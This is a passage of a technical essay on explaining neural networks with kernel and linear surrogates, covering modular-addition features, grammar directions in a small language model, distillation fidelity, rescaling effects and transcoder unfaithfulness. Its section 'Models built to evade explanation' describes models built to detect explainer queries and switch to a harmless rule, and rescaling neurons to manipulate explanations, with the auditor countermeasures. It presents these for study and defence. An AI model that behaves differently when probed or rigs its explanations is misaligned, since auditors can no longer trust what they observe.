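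Earlier research had worked out the algorithm. The hidden neurons compute waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), for whole numbers k from 1 to 14. Squaring their sum multiplies the waves together, which produces waves in a + b and a − b. The output layer combines these so that the difference waves cancel and the sum waves peak at the correct answer. Each k has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

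Lin found two blocks of 56 eigendirections, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. To compare a block with a family of waves, Lin added up the squared inner products between the eigendirections and the waves. The sum is 28 if the family lies wholly inside the block. It was 27.54 for the block with the larger eigenvalues and the waves in a, and 26.53 for the other block and the waves in a + b. Random vectors gave about 1.8, close to the 1.86 expected by chance for 56 directions out of 841.

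These scores are less specific to waves than they look. The 28 waves in the variable *a* together span every function of *a* that averages zero, so a score of 28 means only that the block contains all such functions. A network that used a lookup table for *a* could get the same score.

Functions of a alone and of b alone are also the kernel's leading directions before training. The input has a separate slot for each value of a and of b, so the first-layer gradients of two pairs overlap only if the pairs share a number. A kernel that depends mostly on shared numbers has these functions as its leading directions, and they fill 28 + 28 = 56 dimensions. Lin confirms that this block matches the waves in a and b at initialization, and traces it to the architecture and the symmetry of the dataset. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from this, but the block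 would be there whatever the network went on to learn.

The other block does change with training. Its overlap with the sum waves starts small and rises smoothly, fastest around epoch 75, when grokking begins. However, the sum waves span the same space as the label columns once we subtract each column's average, so this part of the match is the alignment between kernel and labels that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had already seen in image classifiers. The difference waves are better evidence of a learned intermediate step, because they don't appear in the labels.

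The two rankings can also differ widely, as they do in this network. If its outputs are close to the labels, the sum waves make up about 97% of the outputs' squared size and the constant makes up the rest. The difference waves and the 56 directions with the larger eigenvalues contribute almost nothing. Yet the network needs the waves in a and b, because it computes the sum waves from them. Ranking by share of the output misses such intermediate quantities. Ranking by eigenvalue can reveal them, but mixed with structure that was there before training.

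Single directions are harder to read than blocks. Adding the same number to every a leaves the dataset unchanged, and this symmetry gives groups of directions nearly equal eigenvalues. Rotating the directions within such a group gives an equally valid set, so a computed direction is usually a blend of waves. In the original version, Lin separated the waves by looking for the combinations that varied most smoothly along a, b, a + b or a − b, which requires knowing that those quantities matter. That version also includes an experiment that needed less prior knowledge, in which Lin adjusted a random input to maximise its score on a direction that matched one frequency. The input came to resemble a wave of that frequency.

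### What grokking adds

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, saw the same development in networks that learned modular addition. Waves kept emerging in the kernel after accuracy on the training examples had levelled off. Their explanation starts from weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters during training. While the kernel of a two-layer network without biases stays fixed, training with squared error reproduces a fraction κ/(κ + 2δ) of the target along each direction, as in ridge regression, where δ is the suitably scaled strength of the decay. The remaining errors are proportionally largest where the eigenvalues are small, and they keep changing the parameters after the network has fitted its training data. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting the output along a direction also strengthens the kernel there. If so, the directions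 that the task needs gradually grow.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also gives weight decay a central role, but there it removes frequencies the network doesn't use. Neither account makes late generalisation a reliable sign of new features. Pracher and colleagues point out that ridge regression trained by gradient descent can grok too, even though its features never change.

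### A one-layer transformer

Lin's transformer experiment is a better test of whether the directions reflect learning. A transformer trained on the same kind of addition uses only a few frequencies, and these vary with the random seed. If the directions match the frequencies used in a particular run, the data and architecture can't explain the match, because they are the same in every run.

The run that Lin analysed in most detail used k = 1 and k = 12, which gives four waves per family. Because the layers' gradients differ in size by orders of magnitude, Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer's parameters. The five leading directions for the attention layer's value and output matrices scored 3.86 out of 4 for combined waves in a and b. Those for the final output matrix scored 3.97 for the sum waves. Random vectors scored about 0.15. In four further runs, with test accuracies of 100%,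 96.9%, 91.9% and 67.0%, the score for the final output matrix was 99%, 80%, 71% and 55% of its maximum, respectively. The match was weaker in networks that generalised less, though four runs are too few to establish a rule.

Lin's formulas show that some of these features can be found without the tangent kernel. For the final output matrix, the tangent kernel is the last-layer kernel, so its eigendirections are the same as those from principal component analysis of that layer's inputs without subtracting their mean. The same holds for the output matrix of the transformer's feed-forward block. The tangent kernel adds information only in earlier layers, where it also reflects how later layers use what they receive.

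### Grammar in a language model

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so Lin used grammatical properties as a substitute. The model was Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained model from Google, and the inputs were 1,024 windows of text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Software labelled the word after each window with 14 features, which covered its part of speech and finer properties such as past tense. Lin approximated the leading directions by Lanczos iteration and compared them with the same number of principal components of the model's activations.

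The measure was the probability that a window with the feature scores higher than a window without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best kernel direction did better than the best principal component for 13 of the 14 features. On three new draws of windows, it did better for 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 features. In the draw where it did better for all 14, its average lead was 0.036. The lead was largest for infinitives (0.982 against 0.891) and close to zero for punctuation.

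The comparison favours the kernel fairly consistently, but it uses the grammar labels to pick the best direction for each feature. An analyst without labels would have to read the directions one by one and could easily misinterpret them. Lin lists the 20 windows that score highest on an "infinitive verb" direction. Most end in "to", as in "started to" or "wanted to". A direction that only detected a final "to" would produce much the same list. Comparing the kernel directions with the last word of each window would help to distinguish these two interpretations.

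The evidence is also correlational, as in the arithmetic experiments, so a direction could track infinitives without the model relying on it. One could test this by changing the parameters along Jᵀuᵢ and checking whether the model's handling of infinitives changes more than the rest of its behaviour.

### Larger models

So far, independent support for Lin's results comes from modular addition. *The Global Empirical NTK* uses a related operator to describe how training changes the internal states of Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters, but it does not search for readable features.

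The most similar intervention on a larger model uses a different decomposition. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 on 5,000 instructions with responses, computed the loss gradient for each, and broke the gradients into 500 shared components, or atoms. Each atom is a direction in parameter space, so Rosser could move the parameters along it and observe the effect. Moving them along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to zero.

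Rosser's method differs from Lin's in how it treats large directions. Before looking for atoms, Rosser scales down the directions in which small parameter changes alter the loss most, arguing that they would otherwise obscure meaningful structure. For squared error, the usual approximation to the loss's curvature is JᵀJ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K = JJᵀ. Rosser therefore suppresses much the same kind of direction that Lin reads first. No one has compared the two methods on the same model, so it is unclear which finds more of the features that a language model uses.

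The more prominent atoms did not reliably have larger effects either. Rosser scored each atom by how similar the gradients of its main documents were. The bulleted-list atom scored only 0.10, while an atom for yes-or-no answers scored 0.65 but raised the share of such answers by just 12 percentage points.

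## How kernel and linear stand-ins mislead

Rosser tested atoms by changing the model and watching its answers. Analysts who read example weights or eigendirections rarely do this. They assume the surrogate resembles the network in more than its outputs on a few test inputs. This can be false in several ways, and fidelity scores don't reveal all of them.

### Inputs unlike the fitting set

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how a surrogate can match on some inputs and fail on others. It takes a pair of numbers (p, q) and computes

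F(p, q) = max(p, 0) + max(q, 0)

Each neuron gives one of the two numbers a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, and both output weights are 1. The empirical NTK is k₁ + k₂. The first layer's gradients contribute k₁, the inner product of the inputs multiplied by the number of neurons that both inputs switch on. The second layer's gradients contribute k₂, the inner product of the neurons' outputs.

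Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate at λ = 0 to two inputs, A = (1, 1) with output 2 and B = (1, −1) with output 1. The example weights are 5/17 and 4/17. The network outputs 2 at both (2, −1) and (−1, 2), but the surrogate predicts 2.06 at the first and 0.88 at the second. Only the second neuron is on at (−1, 2), which is not true of A or B. If all the held-out inputs resembled (2, −1), the surrogate would look nearly perfect.

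The power function from the section on targets is a warning sign here, since it is 0.59 at (2, −1) but 2.72 at (−1, 2). In this case, the analyst can fix the surrogate by adding (−1, 1), with its output of 1, to the fitting set. The surrogate then equals the network at every input.

The choice of kernel matters most far from the fitting examples. Doubling an input doubles both this network's output and the prediction of a surrogate that uses the network's own kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarities fall to zero far from the fitting examples, so the prediction falls to zero while the network's output keeps growing.

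Simplified versions of larger networks have similar problems. Researchers trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified their internal representations with tools such as singular value decomposition, which can keep only the most important directions. The simplified networks consistently matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on tests of systematic generalisation, which require a model to apply what it learned to new kinds of cases. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalised. In other cases it generalised better than the original, which could lead an analyst to credit the network with a rule it had not learned. The researchers altered the networks' internals instead of fitting separate models, so the size of the gap may differ for kernel surrogates.

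A linear surrogate can stop matching its target in the same way, as Eshbaugh's did in low-income districts. An average fidelity score can hide such failures. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local surrogate matched its target less closely near the input being explained than farther away. Most of the sampled inputs were farther away, so they dominated the average. Analysts should therefore report fidelity separately for each source of inputs, and for inputs near the one being explained.

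A stricter remedy requires the surrogate to equal the model on every input in a chosen domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes ways to do this for surrogates such as decision trees and rule lists, and notes that the difficulty depends strongly on the types of model involved. Three fitting inputs were enough for the two-neuron network, but a large network could need millions.

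### Why imitation falls short

Networks trained to imitate other networks often fail to match them, even when an exact match is possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) investigated why. They trained a student network on a teacher's outputs and measured how often the two chose the same class. In an easy case, with small networks and handwritten digits, agreement on test images exceeded 99% once the student had seen enough examples. With ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly.

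One possible cause is that the student is trained on too few kinds of input, so it can match the teacher on all of them and still differ elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues tested this by training students on more varied images, with an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher. The best method, which blends pairs of images, produced 86% agreement on test images, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at the same temperature. Using images that the teacher had not trained on didn't help much either, with agreement reaching about 85% at best.

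Even these figures overstate how much the students had learned about their particular teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a second, independently trained teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, presumably because accurate models agree on many images anyway.

The evidence was much stronger for the other possible cause, optimisation. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 78.95% of its training images after 300 epochs, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor match when the mixture contained up to 25% of the teacher's weights, but agreement rose to nearly 100% at 37.5%. Agreement on test images was about 77% whether or not the student started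 from the teacher's initial weights.

Kernel ridge regression removes the optimisation problem, because its formula gives the best fit directly. Stanton and colleagues found that extra images helped their students match the teacher on new inputs, but made the training images harder to match. Agreement on the training images was 95% with 50,000 synthetic images added, and dropped to 60% with the heaviest distortions. The formula avoids this trade-off, so for a kernel surrogate at λ = 0, extra inputs mainly add computation.

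These advantages depend on solving the equations accurately. If the analyst fits the weights with an iterative optimiser, as Engel and colleagues did, stopping too early can bring the problem back. The formula also doesn't fix poor coverage. The surrogate for the two-neuron network was the exact solution for A and B, but it still predicted 0.88 at an input where the network outputs 2.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later found, again, that students agreed with their teachers less than 100% of the time in every case. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, it found that students of the same architecture gained more accuracy when they matched their teachers more closely. That helps someone who wants an accurate student, but an analyst who wants to explain a network still has to measure how closely the student matches it each time.

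### Rescaling the network changes the explanation

Even a perfect match doesn't settle the explanation, because two networks can compute the same function with different parameters and have different empirical NTKs. Take a two-layer ReLU network

F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(wⱼ·x, 0)

If we multiply every first-layer weight vector wⱼ by a positive number c and divide every second-layer weight aⱼ by c, F stays the same at every input. Each neuron's output becomes c times as large, and the second layer cancels the change.

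The gradients do change. When neuron j is on, the derivative of F with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx, which is now c times smaller. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is the neuron's output, which is c times larger. Each kernel value multiplies two gradients together, so the kernel matrix changes from K₁ + K₂ to

K₁/c² + c²K₂

where K₁ comes from the first layer and K₂ from the second. At c = 3 this is K₁/9 + 9K₂, which makes the second layer's part 81 times as large relative to the first layer's. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used the same rescaling to change several measures of how flat the training loss is around a solution, without changing the network's function.

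In the first section, the kernels of the two networks that compute 6x were multiples of each other, so their surrogates at λ = 0 were identical. Here K₁ and K₂ are generally not multiples of each other, so the explanation can change even at λ = 0. The table below shows the effect on the two-neuron network, with A and B as the fitting examples and (2, −1) as the new input.

| c | Weight on A | Weight on B | Term for A | Term for B | Prediction |
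|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.005 | 1.92 | 0.09 | 2.01 |

B contributes more to the prediction than A at c = 1, but A contributes 95% of it at c = 3. A fidelity check on this input would not reveal the change, because the network's output stays at 2 and the surrogate's prediction barely moves. Adding (−1, 1) to the fitting set makes the surrogate exact everywhere for any c, but the terms for A and B still change with c, from 0.75 and 1.25 at c = 1 to 0.99 and 1.01 at c = 3.

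Switching to the last-layer kernel helps only partly. If every neuron has the same c, the kernel becomes c²K₂, which leaves the surrogate at λ = 0 unchanged. But c can differ between neurons, and then this kernel's pattern of similarities changes too.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied the same problem in rankings of a network's components by gradient size. Transformers contain attention heads, which compare positions in a text using two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the output unchanged. Kim proved that, when the gradients aren't zero, such rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median overlap of one head. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, the two rankings disagreed on four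 of the 22 heads to remove from a sentiment classifier. After pruning, one version had 50.92% accuracy and the other 94.84%.

These rescalings are deliberate, and ordinary networks may be much closer to balance. Kim found that equalising the sizes of the paired weights in eight public models required c between 0.837 and 1.077. Even that range matters for a kernel, because the relative size of the two gradient contributions changes by a factor of c⁴, so c = 0.837 roughly halves it. Kim also points out that some compression tools routinely rescale weights, so an analyst may receive a rescaled network without knowing it.

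Scale is arguably a real property of the network, because it affects training. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescaled networks before training without changing their functions, and on CIFAR-10 they reached the usual accuracy in two-thirds as many epochs. The kernel should therefore change with c if the analyst wants to know how the network would respond to further training, but this dependence is a defect if the aim is to explain why the network gives a particular output.

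In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue that many such inconsistencies arise because people don't state how they measure distance between parameter settings. If G is the matrix that defines this distance, the corresponding kernel is ∇F(x)ᵀG⁻¹∇F(x'). The usual kernel sets G to the identity. When we rewrite the parameters and convert G to match, the factors of c cancel and the kernel remains K₁ + K₂.

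This works for someone who knows which parameters were the original ones. An analyst who receives only the rescaled network can't tell what c was, so can't convert G. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish between describing one network in new coordinates and moving to a different setting that computes the same function. They leave the second case, which is the relevant one here, for future work.

The analyst can instead choose the scale by a fixed rule, such as giving each neuron's input weights the same length as its output weight in a two-layer network. Kim's version of this balancing restored identical decisions in every test. Another option is a kernel that rescaling can't affect. Lebeurrier and colleagues factor a ReLU network's empirical NTK into a part that records which neurons each input switches on and a part that depends only on the weights. Rescaling changes only the second part.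 Without that part, the kernel for a two-layer network without biases is the number of neurons that both inputs switch on, times the inner product of the inputs. F still lies in this kernel's function space, but the kernel counts a neuron with a negligible effect on the output as much as one with a large effect.

Both remedies make the explanation reproducible, but they produce different contributions. The two-neuron network is already balanced at c = 1, where A and B contribute 0.88 and 1.18. With the kernel that ignores the weights, they contribute 0.5 and 1.5. It is therefore safer to recompute the terms at several scales and rely only on rankings that hold at all of them.

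### Similarities that need their own explanation

Suppose a surrogate attributes a photograph's high dog score to its similarity to 40 training photographs of dogs. If the surrogate computes that similarity from the network's own gradients, it uses the network's features without explaining them, and the analyst still has to find out why the gradients are similar for those photographs.

A surrogate can match the network exactly and still explain nothing. In an extreme case, the kernel is k(x,x') = F(x)F(x'), which is valid and has the network's output F as its only feature. If we fit the surrogate with λ = 0 to one example x₁ with a non-zero output, that example gets the weight 1/F(x₁), and the surrogate equals the network everywhere. But computing the similarity between x and x₁ already requires F(x), the output we wanted to explain.

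The empirical NTK is less extreme, but its features also contain the network's output. *Theory IIIb* (2018) shows that in a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the sum, over all the weights in any one layer, of each weight times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Each layer's gradients are therefore enough to reconstruct F. This lets the kernel express F, but it also means that the similarity scores already contain much of the network's computation.

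Engel and colleagues say that an ideal kernel surrogate would "have decomposed the reasoning" behind the network's confidence into similarities to training examples. It would decompose the arithmetic correctly, but calling this the network's reasoning is too strong if nobody can say what makes two examples similar.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) treats the surrogate as a model of the mental calculation a person must do to get from a concept-based explanation to the prediction. It argues that a complex surrogate "just shifts the interpretation issue downstream". By this standard, a weighted sum over 40 photographs is easy to follow only if the person can also estimate how similar each photograph is to the new input. An analyst can test whether people can do this by showing them pairs of inputs and asking which pairs have the higher kernel value.

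A generic kernel is not taken from the network. With a Gaussian kernel on a loan applicant's income, debt and age, anyone can see why two applicants count as similar, but the surrogate matches the network less closely. Linear surrogates are even more transparent but can fail completely. Eshbaugh gives an example in which one accounted for none of the variance in the outputs of a network that had learned x·sin(x).

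The borrowed similarities still have some uses. When the empirical NTK scores a group of images as similar, a person can check whether they share an unwanted feature, such as the yellow square in the backdoor experiment by Engel and colleagues. Fitting a generic kernel to the same outputs also helps. If it matches the network about as well as the empirical NTK does, the analyst can use the simpler explanation. If it does much worse, the difference in fidelity indicates how much of the match depends on features that still need an explanation.

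### The same outputs by different steps

A surrogate with a generic kernel depends on the network only through F(X), the network's outputs on the fitting set. Any two networks with the same outputs on that set therefore get the same surrogate, however differently they compute those outputs.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) discusses transcoders, which are simplified replacements for layers inside a network. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input using features that are active only occasionally, so that people can try to interpret each one. It can learn to give the right output by a different mechanism from the layer's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by quite different steps.

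*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way a stand-in can mislead. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers as well as their own. If a layer 1 feature in the original network triggers one in layer 2, which triggers one in layer 3, the transcoder can connect the first feature straight to layer 3. In a toy model of logical operations with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders replaced these deep chains with sums of shallow connections while still matching the original's behaviour. An analyst who read the transcoder would think the network used fewer steps than it did.

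Transcoders for real language models don't always match the model's behaviour either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers replace all of a model's activations with the transcoder's reconstructions, the most likely next token stays the same on only about 50% of prompts. It also describes how researchers can get an exact match on a single prompt by keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding a correction for each layer's error. Because that match comes partly from the corrections, it is weak evidence that the transcoder's features compute the same things as the model's.

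*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to output matching as a criterion, because it tests behaviour and can't distinguish two mechanisms that always behave alike. The same objection applies to judging any kernel surrogate by its fidelity.

Taking the kernel from the network only partly solves this problem. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) studied small networks whose neurons all start with the same feature and the same contribution to the output. The networks differ only in the relative size of each neuron's input and output weights. In one network, eight neurons end up sharing the learned feature equally, while in another, one neuron learns it and the contributions of the other seven shrink to zero. Both networks converge to the same function, so regression with a generic kernel gives the same fit for both.

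The empirical NTKs of Wang's two networks can differ, but the difference may be misleading. When a neuron's contribution vanishes in the second network, its output weight goes to zero while its input weights stay large. In one example, the squared length of the input weight vector approaches 32. The derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's output weight therefore stays large too, so the neuron adds to the similarity of any two inputs that activate it. Two inputs can score as similar because they both activate seven neurons that have no effect on the output.

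One proposed remedy is to match derivatives as well as outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder when its output responds differently from the original's to small changes in the input. A kernel surrogate can do something similar by adding the network's input derivatives to its regression targets, and the solution still has a closed form. This helps to rule out surrogates that match only at the fitting inputs. However, two networks that compute the same function everywhere also have the same input derivatives. Telling them apart requires matching the parts of the network separately, or changing a part and comparing the effects. In Wang's second network, deleting one of the seven vanished neurons would leave every output unchanged, while deleting the one remaining neuron would remove the learned feature.

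### Models built to evade explanation

A developer can also create a mismatch on purpose. LIME queries a model on artificial variants of an input, and these often look unlike real data. The developer can train a detector to recognise them, then build a model that uses one rule for real inputs and a harmless rule for the variants.

Suppose a lender's model rejects real applicants because of their postcode, but switches to using income whenever a detector recognises a query from an explainer. A surrogate fitted to those queries will make income appear to drive the decisions. It will also match the model very closely on further queries from the explainer, because the model uses income for those too. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that this kind of evasion works against widely used explanation methods that rely on perturbed inputs.

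An auditor can detect the evasion by comparing the surrogate with the model's decisions on real applicants. The auditor can also fit the surrogate to real cases from the start and keep the choice of cases secret. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* checks the validity of the artificial inputs separately from fidelity, and measures how many of them look anomalous. If a simple detector can tell the artificial inputs from real ones, a dishonest developer's model can too.

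A kernel surrogate is less exposed to manipulation than LIME because it can use ordinary inputs. It is more exposed if the analyst fits it to synthetic images, as Mahowald and colleagues did to save computation. Using the network's own kernel also lets the developer manipulate the explanation by rescaling the neurons before handing over the parameters. In the two-neuron example, rescaling reversed which training example mattered more. No behavioural test can detect this, because the network's behaviour doesn't change. Rescaling every neuron to a standard balance before computing the kernel prevents it.

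### The case against approximate explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the original model could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly on data with a few meaningful variables. Ras and colleagues cite her when they advise readers to ask whether another algorithm could do the job before choosing a deep network.

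*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives an idea of how often an approximate explanation can be wrong. It used explanations of positive decisions as rules to predict the model's other decisions. On three lending datasets, LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, where a false positive is a predicted approval that the model would not have given. Explanations copied from the model's own rules had a rate of zero, but such explanations were available only because the model consisted of readable rules, which is the kind of model Rudin recommends.

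A kernel surrogate changes the first half of the dilemma. A surrogate that uses the network's own kernel can in principle match the network everywhere, but it can't replace the network, because each new similarity score requires running the network and often computing its gradients. It is therefore no simpler than the network. A surrogate with a generic kernel can replace the network, but it is usually only approximate, so Rudin's second objection applies in full.

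Defenders of surrogates reply that an explanation only has to be right about the questions it is meant to answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by defining an interpretability task as a distribution of questions about the system, a set of permitted surrogates and a measure of error. The questions can be causal, such as what the output would be if some part of the network were different. A surrogate could then be good enough for predicting the effect of small changes to an input but useless for predicting the effect of removing a neuron.

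This is a good defence when people can check what the surrogate suggests. For example, a developer can test LIME's finding that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" by deleting the word and seeing whether the classification changes. If the surrogate was wrong, the developer has lost a few minutes. Similarly, an auditor of someone else's network can't replace it but can use a surrogate to choose which cases to examine.

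The defence is weaker when the explanation is the final product. A rejected loan applicant given a reason by a surrogate has no practical way to test it, and high average fidelity is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the model in that applicant's case. Here Rudin seems right that the lender should either use a model whose actual rule it can state or check the reason by changing the relevant facts in the application and rerunning the real model.
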